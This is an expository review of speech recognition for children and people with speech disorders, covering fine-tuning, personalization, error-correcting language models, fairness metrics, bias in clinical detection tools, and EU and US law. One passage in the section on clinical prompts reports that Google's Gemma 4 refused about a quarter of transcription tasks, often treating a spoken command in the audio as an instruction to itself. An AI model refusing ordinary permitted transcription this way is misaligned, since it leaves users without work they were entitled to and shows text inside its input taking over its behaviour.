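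Fine-tuning can improve recognition of children's speech even when the training speakers are elderly. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) reports a word error rate of 38.5% for children who weren't native speakers. Fine-tuning on native-speaking children lowered it to 26.7%, and fine-tuning on native-speaking elderly people lowered it to 29.2%, a reduction almost four fifths as large. Elderly voices can't have taught the model much about children's voices, so the likely reason is that all the groups came from one collection, with many short, spontaneous sentences.

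Speech recognizers trained on more varied children's speech work better on new collections. *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026) describes a training set drawn from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children. Fine-tuning on it generally improved three recognizers on four other collections of children's speech. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) also found that recognizers trained on several collections generalized better than those trained on one, though the mix of collections affected the results.

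Adaptation that works on quiet recordings can still fail on noisy ones. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on two Dutch collections, after fine-tuning five of them on about eight hours of JASMIN, the quiet one. On other JASMIN recordings, unadapted Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 16.9%, and fine-tuned versions of the medium and large models reached 5.5%. Some children may have been in both the training and the test recordings, which would make the fine-tuned models' error rates misleadingly low.

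The other collection, DART, contains recordings of third-year primary school pupils reading mostly single words, often in noisy rooms. The fine-tuned medium model had an error rate of 70.4% on DART. Fine-tuning the large model raised its error rate slightly, from 77.6% to 78.4%. Lathouwers and colleagues describe a 7.2-point gain from fine-tuning the large model on DART, but that figure compares the fine-tuned medium model with the unadapted large one.

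### Altered and synthetic speech

Developers who can't get more recordings can alter the ones they have. Pitch shifting moves an adult's harmonics up towards a child's, and time stretching slows a recording without lowering its pitch, so a 200-millisecond vowel might last 250 milliseconds. Both take little effort, and the transcript stays valid. But a pitch shift that leaves the formants alone produces a high voice in an adult-sized vocal tract, and uniform stretching lengthens every sound by the same factor, whereas the timing of ataxic dysarthria is irregular. Given these limits, it is not surprising that earlier attempts to make adult speech childlike had mixed results.

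Voice cloning is a newer option. The software imitates a voice from a few seconds of audio and can then read any text in that voice. Goodarzi and colleagues cloned the voices of 80 children from one short clip each and generated 16,000 utterances. Training Whisper on these utterances alone lowered its error rate on real ENNI recordings from 19.8% to 16.4%, about 30% of the improvement from training on real recordings. Training on both gave an error rate of 9.2%, no better than the 8.8% from real recordings alone.

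The words in the synthetic speech mattered more than the voices. Training on ENNI stories read in the cloned voices of MyST pupils gave an error rate of 17.7% on ENNI. Training on science-tutoring text read in the cloned voices of ENNI children gave 24.5%, which was worse than no training. The clones also seem to lack much of what makes real children hard to transcribe, since unadapted Whisper had an error rate of 7.7% on cloned ENNI voices and 19.8% on real ones. A developer who tests a tool on synthetic child speech will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

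Adding synthetic speech to real recordings can improve recognition for a single patient. The stroke patient in Muller and colleagues' study had earlier taken part in *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025), which had less than an hour of his dysarthric speech. According to Muller and colleagues, synthetic speech lowered the character error rate of a fully fine-tuned Whisper model from 14.7% to 12.2%, and that of a Hungarian recognizer from 8.9% to 7.3%. The patient was unusual because, as a university teacher, he also had 13 hours of lectures recorded before his stroke.

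### How much speech must one person record?

Personalization, or fine-tuning a recognizer on one person's recordings, can work well for disordered speech. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) at Google's Project Euphonia personalized models for 432 people who had each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6%, compared with 31% for a recognizer built for typical speech. On short phrases, the personalized models were more accurate than expert listeners.

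Recording 1,500 phrases took participants in the project four to seven hours, so Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, tested how few would do. They counted the people whose error rate on home commands, such as "Turn on the radio", was 15% or less. At that rate, Google's voice assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly. The table gives the percentage of people who reached it after training on different numbers of phrases:

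| Severity | People | None | 10 phrases | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All their phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45 | 78 | 93 | 96 | 99 |
| Moderate | 62 | 10 | 32 | 60 | 81 | 94 |
| Severe | 49 | 10 | 8 | 27 | 47 | 69 |

Adapting the tool with 50 phrases, less than four minutes of speech, was enough for nearly everyone with a mild impairment. For about a third of the people with severe impairments, using all their phrases, typically about two hours of speech, wasn't enough. The true share is probably higher, because the study included only people who had managed to record more than 1,000 phrases. The researchers also tested spontaneous speech from 15 people, and adapting with 250 phrases cut errors on it by 45% on average.

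People need to provide fewer recordings of their own when the starting model has already been trained on disordered speech. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025), a Whisper model already tuned on many dysarthric speakers did better after 128 recordings from the user than ordinary Whisper did after 256. *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024) reports that adding about 1,000 hours of disordered speech to a general model's training closed 64% of the gap between that model and personalized ones, without any recordings from the users.

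The newest method adapts to each user through examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to use a few recordings of a speaker, with transcripts, as those examples. On Euphonia recordings of people who weren't in its training data, the word error rate was 16.3% without examples, 11.3% with five and 9.5% with 19. Five examples from a different speaker raised it to 18.8%, so the model was using the voice in the examples. On a smaller test set, a recognizer retrained for each user still had a lower error rate, 11.3% against 13.9% for the prompted model. For people with severe impairments, the rate with 19 examples was 26.7%.

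Muller and colleagues adapted a model to the speech of one severely affected patient. Five minutes of his recordings lowered the character error rate from 29.5% to 22.5%, ten minutes lowered it to 18.9%, and thirty minutes lowered it to 14.2%. With thirty minutes of recordings, the model still got 30% of his words wrong.

People can now adapt these tools themselves. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy whom strangers struggle to understand, adapted Whisper with LoRA on a desktop computer. He used 765 recordings of himself reading aloud in European Portuguese, a little over three hours of speech. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) reports that the word error rate of Whisper large-v3 fell from 30.4% to 12.4% on 100 test sentences. Fernando Lobo wrote those sentences without seeing the training sentences, and Condado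 recorded them on a different day. An app now reads the transcripts aloud about two seconds after Condado stops speaking. He uses it to order coffee and talk to colleagues, though he and Lobo haven't yet measured its accuracy in conversation.

A personal model becomes less accurate as a progressive illness changes the person's speech, as Tomanek and colleagues found in people with ALS. For the two people with enough data, replacing half of the early training recordings with the same number of late ones cut the word error rate on late speech by roughly 14 to 32 percentage points for one and 10 to 15 for the other. Having many early recordings therefore does not remove the need for new ones.

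### When a better transcript hides the disorder

When Condado recorded his training sentences, the written sentences served as the transcripts. If he says something close to "d" where the text has "t", training on that recording and its text teaches the model to write "t". This is useful when the tool is interpreting his speech, but an assessor reading the output would not see the substitution.

The danger is greater when a clinic follows a patient over time. If it retrains the model of a patient with ALS every few months, the error rate could stay level for a year while the patient's family understands less and less. Using examples from the latest visit in the prompt could have the same effect. A clinic that needs a recognizer for both the patient's own use and measurement should adapt one for the patient and keep a separate one unchanged for measurement.

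### Correcting the transcript with a language model

A language model can correct a transcript without hearing the recording. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, trained Meta's LLaMA 3.1 on 130,000 pairs of automatic and correct transcripts from the Speech Accessibility Project. They also gave it the recognizer's confidence in each word. A simple version of that score is

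confidence = 1 + (1 / ln V) × Σ p ln p

where V is the number of possible outputs and p is the probability of each. It is 1 if the recognizer puts all the probability on one output and 0 if it spreads it evenly. In one example, the recognizer wrote "how many rafelles" with a confidence of 0.61 for the last word, and the correct text was "how many refills".

The researchers tested the corrector on two sets of recordings from the project and on mild to moderate speakers from TORGO. These are the word error rates in per cent:

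| Recordings | Uncorrected | Corrected without confidence | Corrected with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that many participants read | 15.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Each participant's own commands and spontaneous speech | 9.9 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| TORGO | 10.8 | 20.0 | 10.6 |

The gain in the first row is probably large because the training data included other people reading the same sentences. On TORGO, correction without confidence scores nearly doubled the errors. The model changed a correctly transcribed "teased" to "asked", a much more common word in its training data, and a correct "what" to the more grammatical "what's".

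The confidence scores prevented most of this damage but brought little improvement on unfamiliar sentences. The TORGO figure of 10.6% also comes from the best of 12 settings, five of which gave more errors than no correction. Even with confidence scores, the model improved 24% of utterances and made 12% worse in the less certain half of participants' own speech. That trade-off might be acceptable for dictating a letter, but not for assessing aphasia or child language.

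How well a corrector works also depends on the data it was trained on. *CHSER* (2025) reports that a corrector trained only on MyST transcripts worked well on MyST but much less well for children reading scripted material.

### Describing the patient to the model

Moure and colleagues found that adding a patient's diagnosis and speech ratings to the prompt barely helps audio-language models and can make them perform worse. With these details, a version of Google's Gemma 4 refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4%, often because it treated a spoken command in the recording as a request to the model.

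The researchers then used LoRA to train two models on recordings with clinical descriptions attached. After this training, the descriptions no longer did harm, but they barely helped. Voxtral Small had a word error rate of 6.6% with the full clinical profile and 6.7% after training on audio alone, and a profile describing the wrong patient worked as well as the right one.

Adding a clinician's description of how the patient speaks seemed to help on the hardest recordings. Where the audio-only model got more than 40% of the words wrong, the word error rate was about 12 percentage points lower with the description. But the researchers chose these recordings because the audio-only model had done badly on them, so any model that made somewhat different mistakes would tend to do better. Such a model would also tend to do worse on the recordings the audio-only model had got right, and the model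 with the description did. For now, a few recordings of a patient are far more useful to a model than a clinician's description.

### Accepting the safe results and checking the rest

Even if no method makes a recognizer reliable for every speaker, it can still save work if there is a way to find the cases it gets right. A recognizer's own confidence is a poor guide across different groups. In Hernandez and colleagues' study, the less certain group of TORGO transcripts had an average confidence of 0.954, almost the same as the more certain group of widely read sentences (0.956). A clinic would therefore have to set a new threshold for each kind of speaker and task.

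Reading tests offer a simpler check, because the program knows the text. Lathouwers and colleagues accepted a recording as correctly read if the transcript matched the text exactly, and left everything else for people. The table gives the results for their best model, with the remainder worked out from the published counts:

| | JASMIN (quiet) | DART (noisy) |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1,550 | 2,343 |
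| Accepted automatically | 651 (42.0%) | 424 (18.1%) |
| Misread but accepted | 11 | 3 |
| Left for people to check | 899 (58.0%) | 1,919 (81.9%) |
| Correctly read but left over | 80 | 859 |

When recordings were accepted only if a model's output matched the text, very few misread ones were accepted, and at least 98.3% of the accepted recordings were correct. A model that transcribes a noisy collection badly can therefore still be trustworthy when its output matches the text. Accepting a match from any of three models would raise the accepted share of DART to about 25%, with 97.9% of the accepted recordings correct. The method doesn't work for conversation or storytelling, where there is no text to match.

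The saving in work is smaller than you would expect from the percentages, because the remaining recordings are the ones with stumbles, noise and unclear words, which take longest to check. They also come disproportionately from weaker readers. Suppose the JASMIN rates applied to every child, so that the software accepted 89% of correct readings and 1.3% of misreadings. A pupil who read 95 of 100 items correctly would have about 15 left for a teacher to check. A pupil who read 20 correctly would have about 81 left, and about one in 18 of the accepted items would be wrong, so the 98.3% wouldn't hold for that pupil.

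Some good readers would also end up in the remainder. On DART, the software accepted only 33% of correct readings. At that rate, the pupil who reads 95 items correctly would have 69 left to check, more than four times as many as in a quiet room. Lathouwers and colleagues don't break down the results by child, but the error rates for young children and unclear speech suggest that a child with a high voice or a speech sound disorder would also have many items left to check. If a school counted every unmatched recording as a reading error, it would mark 859 correct DART readings as wrong.

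## Whom does automated assessment treat unfairly, and what would fair testing require?

Suppose a school uses software to test reading speed and gives extra help to any pupil who scores below 90 correct words per minute. Maya and Leo each read 95 words correctly in a minute. The software wrongly marks 2% of Maya's correct words as errors and 12% of Leo's, perhaps because Leo has a lisp. Maya scores 93 and Leo 84, so the school gives extra help only to Leo, although the two read equally well.

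Lowering the cut score to 83 would clear Leo, but a pupil with a voice like Maya's who reads only 85 words correctly would also score 83 and get no help. No single cut score is right for both voices as long as the software's errors depend on the voice.

### Three definitions that can't all hold

Researchers define fair treatment in several ways. Equal error rates mean that the tool makes mistakes equally often in each group. Equal true positive rates, also called equal opportunity, mean that it finds the same share of the people who have a disorder in each group. *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) also uses a stricter standard, equalized odds, which adds that the tool must wrongly flag the same share of healthy people in each group. Calibration within groups means that the predicted probabilities match the actual rates in each group. If a tool gives some children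 a 30% probability of a disorder, about 30 in every 100 of them should have one, whichever group they belong to.

These standards conflict when a disorder is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a tool finds 80% of children with a disorder and wrongly flags 10% of the others, in both of these groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children with a disorder | 100 | 400 |
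| Correctly flagged | 80 | 320 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Missed | 20 | 80 |
| Share of all results that are wrong | 11% | 14% |
| Share of flagged children who have a disorder | 47% | 84% |

The tool meets the equalized odds standard exactly, but its overall error rates differ, and a flag means much less in group A than in group B. If p is the share of children with a disorder, the share of flagged children who really have one is

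p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. With the same TPR and FPR in both groups, the result still changes with p. Moving the cut score for group A until a flag means the same in both groups would make the true and false positive rates unequal. Only a tool that makes no mistakes could escape the conflict.

The choice between the standards should therefore depend on what happens to a flagged child. If a flag leads only to a free appointment with a pathologist, missed children lose the most, so equal true positive rates matter most. If a flag can move a child into a special class, the school also needs to know how often flags are wrong in each group.

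### When the disorder defines the group

Fairness measures usually compare groups by a trait that shouldn't affect the result, such as sex, but in speech assessment the trait is often what the test is meant to detect. A lisp has nothing to do with reading ability, so a fair reading test accepts the words of a child with a lisp as often as those of an equally good reader without one. An articulation test is meant to detect the lisp, so a program that transcribed every child's intended words perfectly would be useless because it would miss it. Equal word error rates for typical and disordered speech are therefore a sensible goal for the reading test but not for the articulation test.

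Many assessments fall between these two. A pathologist who asks a child with cerebral palsy to tell a story may want to measure grammar, but the child's dysarthria causes recognition errors that lower the score. The useful comparison is between children with and without dysarthria whose grammar is equally good. If θ is a child's true ability, a fair test needs

average score (θ, dysarthria) = average score (θ, no dysarthria)

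for every value of θ. Someone has to establish θ without the recognizer, which in practice means trained people listening to recordings.

For software that detects a disorder, testers can't check equal opportunity by comparing patients with healthy people, because a true positive rate exists only for people who have the disorder. They have to compare groups of patients by age, sex or dialect. Differences in severity complicate the comparison, because mild disorders are harder to detect. If one group's cases are mostly mild and another's mostly severe, the tool will miss a larger share of patients in the first group even if it treats every voice alike.

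### Voice disorders: 83% with or without the voice

Estevez, Bonomi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Global Metrics*, examined a system that decides from a spoken phrase whether someone has a voice disorder. It was right about 83% of the time on a public collection of German speakers. A program they trained only on each person's sex and age group was also right 83% of the time.

The make-up of the collection explains why:

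| Speakers | Number | With a voice disorder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 14–30 | 420 | 24 |
| Men aged 14–30 | 195 | 30 |
| Women aged 31–55 | 402 | 89 |
| Men aged 31–55 | 316 | 69 |
| Women aged 56 and over | 280 | 93 |
| Men aged 56 and over | 361 | 96 |

Classifying everyone aged 30 or under as healthy and everyone older as disordered would be correct for 83% of these people. The audio system made mistakes in the same pattern, often classifying healthy people over 55 as disordered and people under 31 with a disorder as healthy.

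Estevez and colleagues tried to remove the link by training on equal numbers of healthy and disordered speakers from each group, but the pattern remained. Training only on older people didn't improve results for older people either. For the young, severity explains part of the problem. Clinicians had graded the hoarseness of 79 of the young women with a disorder, and 32 had a grade of zero, meaning their voices sounded normal. When the researchers counted only patients with moderate or severe hoarseness, the miss rate for young women fell by 36%, and the system missed almost none of the young men, though there were only nine.

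The researchers also argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a missed disorder can go untreated while a false alarm usually leads to some extra tests. They weighted a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm. The expected penalty is then lowest if the system flags anyone whose probability of a disorder is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. They compare the system's total penalty with that of giving everyone the same answer. Flagging all 361 older men gives a penalty of only 16, one for each healthy man. A system that correctly cleared eight of the healthy men but missed ten patients would be right 95% of the time, but its penalty would be 38, with 8 from the remaining false alarms and 30 from the misses.

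Group-specific calibration, which trains a separate formula for each group to turn the system's raw scores into probabilities, made the system less overconfident and improved its decisions on average. It could not make the system better at telling healthy and disordered voices apart. In every group except men aged 31–55, the probabilities were still little better than assigning everyone the group's overall rate of disorders.

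This kind of calibration is also risky outside the laboratory, because the collection surely doesn't reflect how common voice disorders are among older men in general. In these data, the odds that an older man has a disorder are 345 to 16. Even if his recording were five times as typical of a healthy voice as of a disordered one, a system calibrated on these data would give him an 81% probability of a disorder. In a town where a tenth of older men have one, the correct probability would be about 2%. A clinic that uses group-specific calibration therefore needs to know how common the disorder is among its own patients.

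### Tests for dementia

Researchers have looked more closely at bias in software that listens for cognitive impairment, a decline in memory, language or reasoning that is often due to Alzheimer's disease. Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, trained classifiers on 229 people describing the same picture. They fed in the output of wav2vec 2.0, the encoder trained on adults reading aloud. These are the results for a subset with equal numbers of women and men, 39 of each with cognitive impairment and 39 of each without:

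| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people found (%) | 74 | 74 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged (%) | 27 | 14 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.769 | 0.824 |

The tool meets the equal opportunity criterion because its true positive rate is the same for women and men, but it wrongly flags healthy women about twice as often as healthy men. A researcher who reported only true positive rates would conclude that the tool is fair.

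AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on the cut score. Gulzar and colleagues use it to tell two problems apart. If two groups have the same AUC but different false alarm rates, moving the cut score for one group can remove the difference. If one group has a lower AUC, the software is worse at separating that group's impaired members from its healthy ones, and moving the cut score only trades false alarms for missed cases. They conclude that wav2vec 2.0 represents women's speech less well for detecting impairment.

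That conclusion is uncertain. The 27% false alarm rate is based on 39 healthy women, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, as large as the gap between women and men. The gap appeared in all three versions of the dataset, at 13 to 18 points, but the versions share many participants.

Which age group the tool seems to treat worse also depends on the measure. AUC was lower for people aged 65 or under (0.746) than for older people (0.831), which suggests that the tool treats the younger group worse. But when the data were balanced only by diagnosis, it wrongly flagged 31% of healthy older people and 16% of healthy younger ones. When women and men were balanced as well, the difference in false alarms disappeared.

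Haghbin and colleagues used a larger sample of 2,058 people speaking English, Spanish or Mandarin. Their two models classify speakers as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. The true positive rate was about 46% for people aged 80 and over, compared with 77–83% for younger groups. It was 44–48% for Spanish speakers and 57–62% for English speakers. These rates are averages over all three categories, including healthy people correctly classified as healthy, so they don't show what share of impaired people the models would identify.

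One of the models uses transcripts made by Whisper. In samples that the researchers checked, the word error rate was 13% in English, 35% in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin, though the Mandarin sample had only nine recordings. Transcription errors may therefore account for some of the Spanish speakers' disadvantage, but they can't be the whole cause, because the other model also did worse in Spanish and it uses Whisper's internal signals instead of a transcript.

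A shortage of recordings doesn't explain the age gap well either, since people over 80 made up 35% of the collection and those aged 46–65 only 12%. Changing how much each recording counts in training helped most. Suppose 35% of speakers are over 80 and 55% are healthy. If age and health were unrelated, about 19% of speakers would be healthy people over 80. If only 10% are, each of their recordings counts 1.9 times. Reweighting raised the rate for the oldest group to 59% for one model and 55% for the other. The improvement suggests that the models had been using old age itself as a sign of illness, but the oldest speakers remained far behind.

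The collection can't be used to test fairness for Mandarin speakers, because every Mandarin speaker in it has mild impairment. A model could classify them all correctly by recognizing the language, and would then label every healthy Mandarin speaker as impaired. The researchers noticed this and used a separate, balanced set of Mandarin recordings.

### A recognizer can improve for everyone and look more biased

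Recognizers have no disorder to detect, so researchers usually measure their bias as a gap in word error rate. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared several ways of calculating that gap. They trained a Dutch recognizer on adult native speakers, and then trained it again with copies of the recordings that they had sped up, slowed down or partly masked. These are the word error rates for people talking to a machine:

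| Speakers | Original training (%) | With altered copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native teenagers | 38.6 | 26.4 |
| Native older adults | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Native children | 48.7 | 38.4 |
| Non-native teenagers | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Non-native adults | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| Average gap to the best group (points) | 13.2 | 18.7 |

Every group improved, but the measured bias rose because the teenagers, who already had the lowest error rate, improved the most. Measured bias can also be low because a model is bad for everyone. A small Whisper model had an average error rate of 56% for these five groups and 54% for ordinary adults on the telephone, so it showed almost no bias by a measure that compares the groups with ordinary adults.

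Patel and colleagues recommend reporting error rates for each group and type of speech, along with the median and the spread. They also want to hear from the software's users, because there is no correct value for bias against which to check a measure. The gap in error rates between groups matters most if a school ranks pupils against each other. If a speech pathologist compares each child with a fixed standard, the recognizer's error rate on that child's speech matters more, and a recognizer that improves for everyone is better even if the gap widens.

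### Dialects and second languages

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested several recognizers on interviews with Black and white Americans and found large racial gaps in all of them. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), Veliche, Huang and colleagues at Meta found that newer recognizers still had the problem. They paid 593 American adults to record voice commands in their own words, and Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers.

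The gap depended heavily on the training data. One of Meta's own models, trained on about 30,000 hours of transcribed video, had error rates of 14.2% and 6.3%. A larger model that was also trained on about two million hours of video, mostly with machine-made transcripts, had rates of 4.9% and 4.0%. Error rates for Black speakers were still significantly higher after the researchers accounted for differences between individual speakers. They cite earlier work that traces such gaps to the sounds and rhythm of African American English rather than its words or grammar.

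The groups overlap, which can make comparisons between them misleading. The Black participants' recordings came disproportionately from men, and Whisper's error rate was twice as high for men as for women. Whisper also had a lower error rate for people whose first language wasn't English (3.8%) than for native speakers (6.1%). This surprising result may have more to do with who volunteered than with accents.

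None of these speakers was under 18, so a school can't use the figures to judge how well a recognizer handles a six-year-old who speaks African American English. Dialect also complicates scoring, because "he running" is a regular way to say "he is running" in this dialect, but children with language disorders leave out such verbs too. A program that counts each missing "is" as an error would make a typically developing speaker of the dialect look impaired. A recognizer that inserts the "is" would hide both the dialect feature and the symptom in a child who does have a disorder. Even with an accurate transcript, the scorer has to know the child's dialect to interpret the sentence.

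Bilingual children present a similar difficulty. In *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Pipelines for Mandarin-English Bilingual Child Language Assessment in Telehealth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition on 53 video sessions in which children spoke Mandarin, English or a mixture. Diarization followed by a medium-sized Whisper model had a word error rate of 35% on the children's speech and 30% on utterances that mixed the languages.

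These rates are similar to the 31% for three- and four-year-olds speaking English in DrivenData's tests, so Whisper doesn't obviously fail on bilingual children. But if a child knows 40 words only in English and 40 others only in Mandarin, and the software recognizes only the English ones, it will count only half the child's vocabulary. A useful test would therefore report errors separately for each language and compare the software's final language scores with a bilingual pathologist's.

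### People missing from the results

Studies can only find bias in the groups they include. Estevez and colleagues left out everyone under 14 because there were too few of them, so their results provide no evidence about hoarse children. Veliche and colleagues left out people over 65 and people who identified as non-binary for the same reason. In the dementia collection, only about 8% of participants have a recorded race, which is too few for a serious check for racial bias. About 35% have no recorded education. Haghbin and colleagues filled these gaps with estimates based on age, sex and language, so their comparison by education partly reflects those other traits.

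Software can also exclude people during the test itself. Suppose 50 of the children tested have a disorder, and the software can't score 20 of them because their speech is too unclear. If it flags 24 of the other 30, the developer could report that it finds 80% of children with a disorder, when it found only 48% of all 50. People whom speech software can't score often have the most severe disorders, and researchers also tend to leave them out of studies.

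A recording that the program can't score may still be useful. If the program refers every unscorable child to a pathologist, the 20 children get the help they need, and the program has referred 44 of the 50 in total. If it returns nothing and nobody follows up, the failure amounts to a missed diagnosis. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also explains what happens to the children whose recordings can't be scored.

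### Is an imperfect tool better than none?

The argument for using these tools now starts from how poorly people are served without them. Haghbin and colleagues say that routine care misses more than half of people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. Wu and colleagues say that a shortage of bilingual clinicians and the work of transcribing recordings often lead to misdiagnosis and delay. On this view, a tool with a 35% word error rate should be compared with what a child would otherwise get, which may be a clinician who doesn't speak Mandarin, or no clinician.

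In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 800 speak a dialect that the software handles well and 200 speak one that it handles badly. A tenth of each group has a language disorder, and the school's pathologists have time to assess 98 children. If they chose children at random, they would find about eight with a disorder in the larger group and two in the smaller one.

Suppose the software finds 75% of disorders in the larger group and wrongly flags 10% of the children without a disorder. In the smaller group it finds only 50% and wrongly flags 30%. It flags 196 children in all, and the pathologists assess every second one. They now find 30 children with a disorder in the larger group and five in the smaller one. Both groups are better off, although the tool is plainly biased. But the pathologists find no disorder in 27 of the 32 children they assess from the smaller group.

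The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that children whom the software passes are no worse off than before. If a worried teacher drops the matter after a child gets a normal score, that child loses a route to help, and this happens most often in the group where the software misses the most disorders. Teachers' referrals are better than random choice, so the real gain would be smaller. A false flag can also lower what teachers expect of a child, worry the family and use up an appointment that another child needed.

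Another, longer-term objection is that a school that buys software because it can't find a bilingual pathologist may stop looking for one. The children who most need a person who understands their speech would then be the most likely to be assessed by software that doesn't process it accurately.

Which side has the stronger case depends mostly on how a school uses the tool. The case for the tool is strong when it adds children to a pathologist's list and never removes any, and when parents and teachers can still refer a child whatever the score. The case is weak when the school uses the score to decide who gets no help. A school that starts with the first use can easily move to the second when appointments run short.

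### What a fair test would include

A fair test needs participants who resemble the people the tool will assess, recorded in the same kind of room, on the same kind of device and doing the same kind of task. Results from adults saying voice commands don't show how well a tool will work on preschoolers telling stories. The test also needs both healthy people and patients from every group, because otherwise the software can use language or age as a shortcut to identify patients. For example, a collection in which nearly every older man is a patient can't show how well the tool would work in a general clinic.

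Results by age, severity and dialect need far more people than most studies have. To estimate a true positive rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a study needs

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

people with the disorder. If 8% of children have it, researchers would have to test about 775 children from each group. Splitting the patients into three age bands, three levels of severity and two dialects gives 18 combinations, or more than 1,100 patients. A developer who can't recruit that many can still publish the number of people and the margin of error in each group, so that a buyer can tell a fair result from an untested one. Severity should be among the groups because recognition errors rise steeply with it, and age because they rise in the youngest children.

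The tool also has to outperform simple alternatives, so its developer should publish the accuracy of a program that uses only age and sex. The voice disorder study showed that such a program can match a neural network. Before the test, clinicians and families should decide how much worse a missed disorder is than a false alarm, since the choice of cut score depends on that judgment.

Assessment tools are usually judged by how well they agree with clinicians, but clinicians make mistakes too. If clinicians often misdiagnose bilingual children, a tool that agrees with them perfectly will repeat those mistakes and appear fair. At least two clinicians who know the child's language and dialect should judge each recording without seeing the software's result. How often they agree with each other shows how much agreement anyone could expect from the software.

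A fairness test's report should count, for each group, the recordings the tool rejected or couldn't score, and treat each one as a failure unless a person follows it up. If the tool passes unclear readings to teachers, the report should also include how much work teachers have to do for each group, since the tool automatically accepts fewer recordings from some children than from others.

Finally, the results apply only to the version that the developer tested. An update can shift everyone's scores, and it can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group. The developer should freeze the version in use, keep a set of test recordings, and rerun the whole comparison by group before releasing a new version. Clinics can't do this for a commercial recognizer that changes without notice, which is a good reason not to build an assessment on one.

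### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies many of these tools as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education*, includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes and systems that assess what level of education a person should receive. Providers of high-risk systems must look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to discrimination.

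Whether software counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes among its high-risk examples software that recommends placements for pupils with special educational needs and software that grades tests counting toward a final evaluation. It leaves out pronunciation and reading tools whose feedback goes only to the learner. A reading program that falls outside the high-risk rules when a child practices with it could therefore come under them if a teacher uses its scores for a grade.

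The rules aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards developers would use to show compliance were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

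Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many state schools and hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform of medical device law might remove medical software from the Act's scope before the rules take effect.

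The 2026 regulation also makes fairness testing easier. Checking whether results differ by ethnicity or health requires data that European privacy law protects especially strictly. Developers and users of AI systems may now process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

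In the United States, the rules come from older laws that don't mention speech software. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, as amended in 2004, forbids schools to use racially or culturally discriminatory tests to decide whether a child has a disability. Schools must test in the language and form most likely to give accurate information, use each test only for purposes for which it is valid, and never rely on a single measure. A school that put a child in special education because of one automated score would break the rule against relying on a single measure, however accurate the software. A teacher's screening to choose how to teach a child doesn't count as a disability evaluation, so a classroom reading app may face none of these requirements.

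Federal law also treats software intended to diagnose a disease or other condition as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration may regulate it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information, including voice recordings. The act doesn't require an assessment's scores to be equally accurate for every child.
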